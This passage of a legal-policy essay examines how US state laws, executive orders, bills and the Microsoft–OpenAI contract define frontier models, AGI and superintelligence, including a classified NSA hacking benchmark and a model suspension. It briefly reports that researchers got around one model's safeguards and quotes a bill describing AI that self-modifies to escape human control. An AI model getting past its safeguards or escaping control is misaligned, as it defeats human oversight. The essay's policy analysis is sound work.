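Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. Regulators can approve a medicine as a product because it generally doesn't become riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if something goes wrong inside the bank, so regulators supervise the whole institution. AI systems can also change after release, because developers keep modifying them. If developers had to report regularly on all their work, nobody would need to decide when a modified model had become a new one.

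Their sample trigger would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The spending counts only if it goes towards broadly capable models with abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". This is close to a description of AGI, but the test is whether a company is trying to build such a model, so the duties would start before anyone succeeded. A company that tells investors it is building AGI would find it hard to deny that aim.

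A small company with a breakthrough would not meet this test. Suppose a company of 40 people spends $60 million, discovers a much better training method and uses 3 × 10^25 operations to build a model as capable as any in the world. It would have no duties under the sample trigger until it spent, or planned to spend, more than $1 billion in a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a related objection, that dangerous abilities might spread to many companies behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer for those companies, apart from making critical infrastructure more resilient, but maintain that the leading developers would still need their own rules. This is a reasonable reply when the small companies are behind, but it doesn't help when a small company is itself at the frontier.

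The state laws would not cover this company either. Its model used fewer than 10^26 operations, so it would not have to publish even the basic report. If the model had used 1.2 × 10^26, the company would have to publish that report and disclose critical incidents, but it would not need a framework for catastrophic risk until the year after its revenue passed $500 million, when its model might already have millions of users.

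Revenue also differs from research spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money on research in a year and sold nothing would meet the Carnegie test, but no state would count it as a large developer. The revenue test is better at identifying companies that can afford to comply than companies doing the most advanced research.

The three states have therefore adopted only part of the proposal. The laws still cover a company because it trains a model above the computing threshold, and its revenue then determines how much it has to do. A large bank that is merely trying out AI is not covered, which avoids one problem that the California Report saw in tests of company size. The states also count affiliates' revenue, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid duties by splitting itself up. SB 53's framework duties, which cover a company's internal governance, the security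 of its unreleased models and its own use of them, are closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted. They thought such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

### Will the definitions drift apart?

State definitions of frontier models have so far converged. New York replaced its own definition with California's, and Illinois used California's from the start. Maldonado warned in 2026, however, that the various legal definitions of frontier models may diverge further and make AI harder to govern.

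The states' rules could still diverge in two ways. First, officials may count computation differently under the same wording. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate its training text. The model would be covered in a state that counts both, since the total is 1.1 × 10^26, but not in one that counts only the training. SB 53's list of what to include doesn't mention generating data, whereas the EU's recital does.

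The definitions could also diverge if one state updates its own. If California acted on its annual review and raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer count as a frontier model there, but it would still count as one in New York and Illinois until they changed their laws too. The states would have to update their definitions together to keep them both current and identical.

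Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities and update the definition regularly. She reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, would instead add a federal definition matching California's.

A matching federal definition would not by itself cancel the states' duties, but California's SB 53 leaves some room for federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal one. The Department of Technology must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as this serves SB 53's purposes. If Congress enacted the House draft's definition, California would therefore have a new reason to keep the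 10^26 threshold, even after it no longer identified frontier models.

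## Executive Order 14409: a classified test for "covered frontier models"

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a model becomes a "covered frontier model" if it does well enough on a classified government test of hacking ability. The order has no computing threshold like the one that the states copied from its predecessor, and it mentions neither AGI nor a date by which AI will reach any level of ability.

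### From Mythos Preview to a signed order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and web browsers. These are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, and whoever finds one first can report it or use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became widely available.

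Officials had been considering reviews of models before release since at least that spring. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the reviews mandatory, while The Washington Times (2026) describes a later draft that made them voluntary. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

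Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said he disliked some aspects of it and, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, did not want to do anything that could impede America's lead over China. Several technology executives had reportedly objected too (SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026)). The administration was also divided, partly over the timing of certain provisions (National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*). The compromise Trump signed 12 days later cut the review to 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

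### How the order works

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to complete two tasks. The lead agencies are the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence service; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks.

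Their first task was to build a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the score at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order contains no other definition of the term, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises this gap as a matter for Congress. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting White House, CISA and Pentagon officials.

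The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days and may help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners". This may be much earlier than the public release, which news reports often describe as the end of the period. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to the public on 1 November, the government's 30 days would begin on 2 August, three months before the public launch.

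Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though the rest of the system is voluntary. The NSA could presumably test any model on public sale. To test an unreleased one, it would normally need the developer's cooperation, but the order doesn't require a developer to do anything when the NSA designates its model.

The order also provides that nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves.

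### Hacking scores and training computation

Unlike a compute threshold, which measures the computation used to train a model, the NSA's benchmark measures how well the model can hack. A model trained with only 3 × 10^25 operations could qualify if it were good at finding zero-day flaws, and a huge model that was bad at hacking would not.

But the result depends on how officials run the test. Suppose it has 100 hacking tasks and the threshold is 60. With its safeguards on, a model might refuse some tasks and complete 45. It might complete 65 with the safeguards off, and 75 when testers add software that lets it plan and retry. The order doesn't specify which score counts. Officials can argue about what counts as training computation, but the total doesn't change when a customer finds a better way to use the model.

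Computation has a clear advantage over testing in timing, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. The NSA could test a half-trained model, but a low score then would not rule out a high one at the end. With a test, a company therefore has to commit its money before it knows whether the finished model will qualify, and the government gets less warning.

Outsiders can estimate a model's training computation, as Epoch AI has done for dozens of models, but only people with access to the classified benchmark can repeat the NSA's test. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company that disagreed with its result could not rerun the test or check whether the NSA had treated a competitor the same way.

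The classified threshold is probably the easiest to change of any in current American or European policy on frontier models. The order requires no public notice or consultation before agencies change the NSA's threshold, while the European Commission would need most of a year to change its compute threshold and California would need a new statute. Better algorithms also don't make the benchmark less useful, because a model that learns to hack with less computation still gets a high score.

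Agencies would still have to decide whether the test's cutoff score should track the best models or a fixed level of danger, a question that Executive Order 14110 also left open. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that people familiar with the plans told Politico the vetting would cover only top-tier American products. This suggests that the cutoff would rise as the best models improve, but outsiders can't confirm it.

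The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which is the British definition of frontier AI. This is the think tank's own interpretation. Under the order, a model that was the world's best at mathematics and medicine but poor at hacking would not qualify.

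### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government first restricted a frontier model seven weeks before the benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and a more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

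The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it perform cybersecurity tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic answered that other models already on the market could do the same tasks, and that network defenders did them routinely. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official, speaking anonymously to Politico, called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

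The suspension was therefore based on export control law, not on Executive Order 14409. The Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to create a licensing system. The suspension did contradict the order's announced policy, but probably not its wording, because the disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under Section 3.

BIS has controlled exports of encryption tools and some military-grade software for decades, but the Atlantic Council considers these powers a poor fit here because they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon. In June 2026 BIS barred an entire class of people from using a working service over the internet, without naming a prohibited use or publishing a threshold. Its short-lived 2025 rule on exporting model weights had set a public threshold of 10^26 operations and had not restricted use over the internet.

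Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. BIS often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register, but it negotiated these terms privately, so other companies could not use them to learn what might get a model suspended.

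OpenAI soon had a similar experience without a formal order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the open launch it had planned. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the delay showed the government was starting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

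### The unpublished framework

A White House official said that agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen its details when they went to a briefing on 4 August, although all but Meta had reportedly commented on a draft. The White House then decided not to publish the framework and to share the criteria for covered models only with developers and researchers who need them. An official said that the government doesn't publish something just because it is unclassified, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of Axios's reporting.

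On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of how the administration limits access to advanced models, with a classified annex if necessary (MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, later declined to produce key documents anyway (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

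Companies do submit models for review. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its new Astra model, and he called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

The framework was still secret on 6 October, when Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that Democrats were again demanding answers. A week later, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests new models.

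On 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said in a joint statement that American developers had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The statement gave a rare view of what companies tell the government. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but wanted faster upgrades to digital infrastructure. The agencies did not identify the vulnerable systems. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that Trump ordered agencies in September to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) It is unclear whether the disclosures came through the framework.

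### The case for secrecy, and its limits

A public hacking test could help attackers by showing them which methods the government considers most dangerous. Developers could also use it to train a model to score just below the threshold. Some of the best test material may come from knowledge that officials can't publish. OpenAI's Chris Lehane welcomed the order, saying that the government can see security threats and use classified systems that companies can't (IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*).

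The Semafor column on obscurity argues that the framework's real use is to give the government an early look at upcoming models, an advantage worth keeping private because it could help the government attack and defend computer systems. The column also doubts that the government is hiding much of a safety test, because the science is too young to certify a model as safe.

Discretion lets agencies add a new kind of test to their benchmark without waiting for anyone's approval, which is useful in a field that changes this quickly. Public criteria written in May would probably have concentrated on software flaws, which had made Mythos Preview famous, but by December the worry was cryptography.

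These reasons justify hiding the test questions better than they justify hiding the whole framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* accepts that officials should withhold details that could help attackers, but objects to concealing the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. The official's remark about unclassified information supports this objection because it implies that at least some of the hidden material isn't classified. The cryptography statement is a small example of the alternative, in which agencies publish their conclusion but withhold the technical details.

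The Atlantic Council writes that "a standard no one can see is one no company can plan around". The burden is also unequal. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies attended the White House briefing, while open-source developers were largely absent from the preview.

Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. When Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government might use its role in choosing partners against companies it was in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company was fighting the label in court. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the other party. It has no evidence that anything like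 this has happened, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But the government can't easily prove its good faith while the criteria are secret.

The NSA's double role also makes errors harder to catch. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't take money from the developers whose models they would judge, so they could check the NSA's work without making the test public. The order requires no report to Congress on how the NSA applies the benchmark.

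Another weakness is that the test covers only hacking, one of the three dangers that Executive Order 14110 listed. A model that could guide someone through making a biological virus but couldn't break into a computer would fall outside the new category. The biological danger isn't remote, since Anthropic reported in September that it had stopped several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons.

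The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary participation would leave gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, while the Center for American Progress argues that they can't really decline after what happened to Anthropic. Both could be right about different companies. A large laboratory with paying customers and government contracts has a lot to lose by refusing. A small developer that publishes its model's weights has less to fear from export controls. The pressure to volunteer is therefore greatest on the companies that officials already watch most closely.

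Even those companies may disclose less if their disclosures can lead to a suspension. For this reason, the Atlantic Council wants review thresholds that do not depend on information companies volunteer.

### Flexible wording or improvisation

Some evidence suggests that flexible wording worked. Officials did not have to decide whether Mythos Preview was AGI or wait for Congress to define a new category. The order came about two months after Anthropic announced the model, and the framework followed two months later. OpenAI submitted Astra for review within weeks.

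The government did not rely on that wording when it acted against Fable 5, though. On 12 June "covered frontier model" was still undefined because no agency had set the threshold. Officials instead used a general power from export law in an unusual way, within hours, and worked out the terms for lifting the restriction in private. Some of this improvisation was avoidable. Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 without replacing its duty to report safety tests. If that duty had remained in force, and if training Mythos Preview had taken more than 10^26 operations, officials would have had a regular source of information about the model before Anthropic announced it.

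The Atlantic Council proposes letting the government suspend a deployed model in an emergency, but only after a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Two committees in each chamber of Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. In the Fable 5 case, Congress would have had the evidence by 14 June. The 30-day limit would have ended on 12 July, 11 days after Anthropic restored access, so it would not have shortened the suspension. It might still have weakened the government's bargaining position, because Anthropic would have known when the suspension was due to end.

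Some members of Congress want to replace the voluntary framework. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to submit covered models to the NSA before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the reviews would examine chemical, biological and radiological dangers as well as hacking. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

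Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month and have promised more oversight of AI companies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. In this process, AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Like the NSA's test, the requirements would depend on a specific ability, but this ability has much more to do with how quickly AI could advance.

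## Texts that do name AGI or superintelligence

A few texts name AGI or superintelligence itself rather than specific abilities such as hacking or recursive self-improvement. The most money depended on the term in a private contract between OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its largest investor.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology. The licence and the companies' other commercial terms excluded AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI's board determined that the company had built AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights only to earlier technology.

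A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its stated mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Excluding AGI from Microsoft's licence prevented a single investor from gaining control of it, but it also let OpenAI's board decide when Microsoft's rights ended. As OpenAI's models became more valuable, OpenAI had more to gain and Microsoft more to lose if the board called one of them AGI.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test for AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems had the "capability" to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Wired later reported that OpenAI's board could still declare AGI on its own under the definition in OpenAI's charter, but that Microsoft had to agree that a system met the financial test.

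Although money looks easier to measure than intelligence, the companies might still have argued over the reported test because it was about profits a system could generate. They might have disputed forecasts of sales and chip prices long before anyone earned the money. Profit is also a poor proxy for generality. A system that only designs drugs might pass because it could earn $100 billion from patents, while one that did every office job better than people might fail because competitors sold equally good systems and the price fell to the cost of running them.

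The companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would be subject to limits on computation well above what the leading models of the day used. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first.

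They changed the agreement again in April 2026, and this time they removed AGI from most of the terms that mattered commercially.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models | Runs to 2032 and includes models built after AGI | Runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue to 2030 regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
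| Developers' access to OpenAI's models through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed |

The clause created a conflict of interest because it let one side alone declare that AGI had been reached. The same conflict would have arisen if the contract had used "commercial success" instead. An independent panel was a reasonable solution, but the panel still needs some way to recognise AGI, and the companies' announcement did not include one.

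Experts on the panel could agree on every test result and still vote differently on whether a system was AGI. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* quotes Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, who co-wrote a commentary in *Nature* in February 2026 arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. That autumn, Hassabis still expected AGI to be two to three years away.

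The term also imposed a single cut-off on gradual progress. Under the 2025 terms, OpenAI would have stopped owing Microsoft a share of its revenue once the panel made its decision, although the model itself would not have changed. The clause affected research too. According to Wired, an unpublished OpenAI paper grading AI systems by general capability became awkward during negotiations with Microsoft, because a published scale might have made it harder to declare AGI later.

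The April 2026 terms avoid these disputes by setting calendar-year deadlines for payments and licences, so neither company has to predict when AGI will arrive. The two companies could make this change by agreement after nearly seven years with the clause, but a legislature that had put AGI into a statute would have to amend the statute.

### Trigger, subject of study or label

In the contract, AGI was a legal trigger, because Microsoft's rights ended once somebody established that AGI existed. AGI can also be a subject of study, as when a text directs officials to investigate it or plan for it. Or a text can use a word such as "superintelligence" only as a label for something it defines in another way or doesn't define at all.

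Policy texts use "AGI" or "superintelligence" as a trigger, a subject of study or a label. Deleting the term shows which. If it is a trigger, deleting it changes someone's rights or duties. If it is a subject of study, deleting it changes what officials must report on. If it is a label, another name could replace it without changing any duty.

The American defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to study AGI. Section 1535 gave the Secretary of Defense until 1 April 2026 to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons, and compare American progress with that of adversaries. It must also develop a policy for how the department would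 evaluate, adopt and control systems more advanced than any that exist, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027.

Section 1535 has no test for whether a particular system is AGI, but the committee can work without one. If its members disagree about whether AGI means outperforming people at most tasks or at nearly all of them, their report can describe both cases and recommend preparations for each. If they choose a poor definition, the main harm is some wasted work, and Congress can ask for another report.

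A company with a legal duty needs more precision because it has to know whether the duty applies before it releases a model. It can't respond to disagreement among experts by complying only in part.

The Pentagon's AGI committee could meet its legal duty with an imprecise study that still fails. It could treat AGI as so remote that its plans require nothing soon, or define it so loosely that the report mostly describes current chatbots. The act ends the committee on 31 December 2027, and Kokotajlo's and Legg's forecasts both concern 2028. Unless Congress extends the committee, it might close shortly before the developments it was supposed to prepare for.

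### Bills that define or ban superintelligence

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which includes a definition of artificial superintelligence. A system would qualify if it had all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
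- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control and pose grave risks to humanity.

The condition about cognitive performance is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the bill requires less cognitive ability for superintelligence than most researchers do. The condition about self-modification combines an ability with a judgment about danger. A developer could accept that its system improves itself but deny that the system is superintelligence because it could not plausibly escape control.

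The bill's main duty depends instead on the same computing threshold that the states use. The bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, and developers would have to take part before releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that released one without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

The bill would require the Energy Department to study superintelligence and to propose options for preventing or managing it if it seemed likely to arise. The bill mentions nationalisation as one possibility. A company would care far more about this study than about the Pentagon's, since officials might conclude that the government should take over its work. But the department could only propose nationalisation, which would need a further decision, and the uncertain definition of superintelligence would not by itself harm a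 company.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Two companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Landes (2026) in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. They would also impose a pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process was working. Violations could lead to up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee.

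The pause would be easier to enforce than the ban, but its scope is very wide. Dozens of models have probably passed this threshold, which the EU also uses, and most of them are far from superintelligent. A company can contest the EU's classification, but these bills would stop its development work.

To enforce the ban, prosecutors would have to prove that a system met the final definition of superintelligence. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a definition that was good enough for a Pentagon report might not survive in court. If the offence required a finished superintelligence, the government could prosecute only after someone had built one. A ban on attempts would avoid this problem, but a court would then have to decide whether a particular training run was an attempt. The computing threshold lets officials intervene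 earlier, but it also stops many harmless projects.

### Executive Order 14434

The most conspicuous official use of "superintelligence" is as a new name for AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". *What's In A Name* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that this applies to official correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order imposes no duties on companies and has no penalties.

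Trump had complained to the United Nations General Assembly a week earlier that the word "artificial" made intelligence "sound fake". In a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the White House justified the new term by arguing that the most advanced systems have gone well beyond copying or automating particular human mental abilities. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) describes the change as part of an attempt to improve the technology's poor public image.

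The White House's reason concerns the most capable systems, but the new term covers far more. For now it means the same as "artificial intelligence" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a provision of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition includes any machine-based system that, given objectives set by people, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. An email program that predicts which messages are spam and moves them out of the inbox would fit.

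Chen uses "superintelligence" as researchers generally do, to mean a system that exceeds leading human experts in almost all areas of thought. The word therefore has at least three meanings in the American debate, and the same system can qualify under one but not another.

| System | Executive Order 14434, for now | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Chen's usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes | No | No |
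| Autonomous agent that matches ordinary people at most tasks and could rewrite itself to escape control | Yes | Yes | No |
| System that surpasses leading experts in almost every field, but works only on request and cannot easily be made autonomous or self-modifying | Yes | No | Yes |

Because the label has a broad meaning, agencies can use it without deciding whether a system is superintelligent in Chen's sense. The broad meaning also makes the word less useful for discussing systems that are. Hindustan Times reports that Simon Coghlan, who teaches digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, called the new name misleading because it blurs the difference between ordinary chatbots and systems that greatly exceed human abilities.

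Suppose an agency offers grants in 2027 for research on "controlling Super Intelligence". Under the interim meaning, a proposal about spam filters would be eligible, although many applicants would assume the agency meant systems more capable than any person. To exclude spam filters, the agency would have to describe the systems it had in mind, and that description would determine who could apply.

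Agencies have adopted the label unevenly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The Russian news article *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (72news, 2026) reports that the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security have rewritten their websites, though traces of the old term remain, and that the Pentagon has renamed its digital and AI office after superintelligence. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" that is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

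The statutes that agencies administer still refer to "artificial intelligence", so officials need both vocabularies. Arnold & Porter suggests that companies may want to keep the old term when they cite existing laws or contracts, but should think carefully about their wording in proposals and filings, because the order says the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term. The Pentagon now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, yet it owes Congress a report on AGI, which researchers usually consider less advanced than superintelligence.

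### "Frontier" in the accord, "AI" in Beijing

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The title uses the president's preferred term, but the subtitle, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", uses the older term "frontier", as do the commitments, which are addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models".

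The signatories had a practical reason to use the term "frontier models", whether or not they discussed it. A commitment by every company that develops "superintelligence" would include the makers of spam filters under the order's interim meaning of the word, and might include nobody in Chen's sense. "Frontier models" suggests a small group of leading developers, although the commitments contain no computing threshold or capability test to determine who belongs to it.

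The accord calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use, including their capabilities, their alignment (whether they behave as intended), and risks from hacking and biological and chemical threats. An internal team and an outside auditor would check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board would oversee them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are supposed to develop standards at regular meetings.

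Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House event but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord might still affect their companies. Arnold & Porter expects that customers could copy the accord's terms into contracts and that courts might treat those terms as evidence of reasonable care. A company that signed and then broke its promises could also face claims of deceptive conduct. A judge in any of these cases could have to decide what "frontier" means. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify" its steps later, and a legislature that did so would first need to define the term.

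Governments can hold talks about AI without agreeing on what to call them. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said that both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of the term, but The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Each government could keep its preferred name because the name did not determine what either had to do. An agreement to halt development at "superintelligence" would have required a shared definition and a way to check whether a system met it.

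In November, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic text on international cooperation, again used the terms "advanced artificial intelligence" and "frontier models".

### How the label could acquire legal force

Executive Order 14434 also started a process that could give the term "Super Intelligence" legal consequences. The president's science and technology adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send Trump a proposed statutory definition. The adviser must also say whether Congress should replace its current definition of "artificial intelligence" with the new one or only amend or widen it, and suggest matching changes to other statutes. No proposal appears to have become public by early December, and the order does not specify whether the White House must publish it.

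Only Congress can adopt the definition, and the effect would depend on how it did so. For example, a federal law might require agencies to check any AI they use to decide benefit claims. If Congress gave the old category a new name, agencies would have to check the same programs as before. If it created a separate category for systems that surpass human experts, nothing would change until another law attached duties to that category. But if it replaced the old definition with the new, narrower one throughout federal law, agencies could stop checking ordinary claims software, even though that safeguard had nothing to do with superintelligence.

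Congress will probably not hurry to adopt the new term. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have little reason to accept a word that Trump has made a test of loyalty. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they use the old term.

Trump has also looked for a way to extend the label to companies without Congress. He posted in late November that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would soon make "super intelligence" mandatory. The Straits Times reports that the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings, but that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and a cost-benefit analysis. It could also be challenged under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. 72news notes that a federal appeals court ruled in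 2015 that the SEC could not force companies to use certain wording. The rule in that case required companies to say whether their products had been found free of minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa.

Even under a valid SEC rule, "super intelligence" would remain a label, because a company would have to use the term regardless of what its products could do. The rule would also fit badly with the commission's main task of protecting investors from misleading statements, since a company that sold a spam filter would have to tell its shareholders that it was in the super intelligence business.

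## Why drafters avoid AGI and dates

A term that triggers a legal duty has to be clear enough for a company to tell whether its product qualifies and for an agency to prove it in court. That is a good reason to keep the term "AGI" out of binding rules, but drafters may have had others.

Few drafters have explained their wording in public, so the evidence for their motives varies in quality. A motive is documented if a drafter or an official text states it, reported if someone else attributes it to the drafters, and inferred if the only evidence is the wording or the pressures on the drafters.

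### What a court would do with "AGI"

*Legal Considerations* points out that when a law leaves a technical term unclear, some companies obey rules that don't apply to them and others break rules without realising it. Even so, Congress often leaves such details to an agency. Until 2024, courts gave agencies a lot of room to fill them in. The paper uses a dispute over electric motors to show what has changed.

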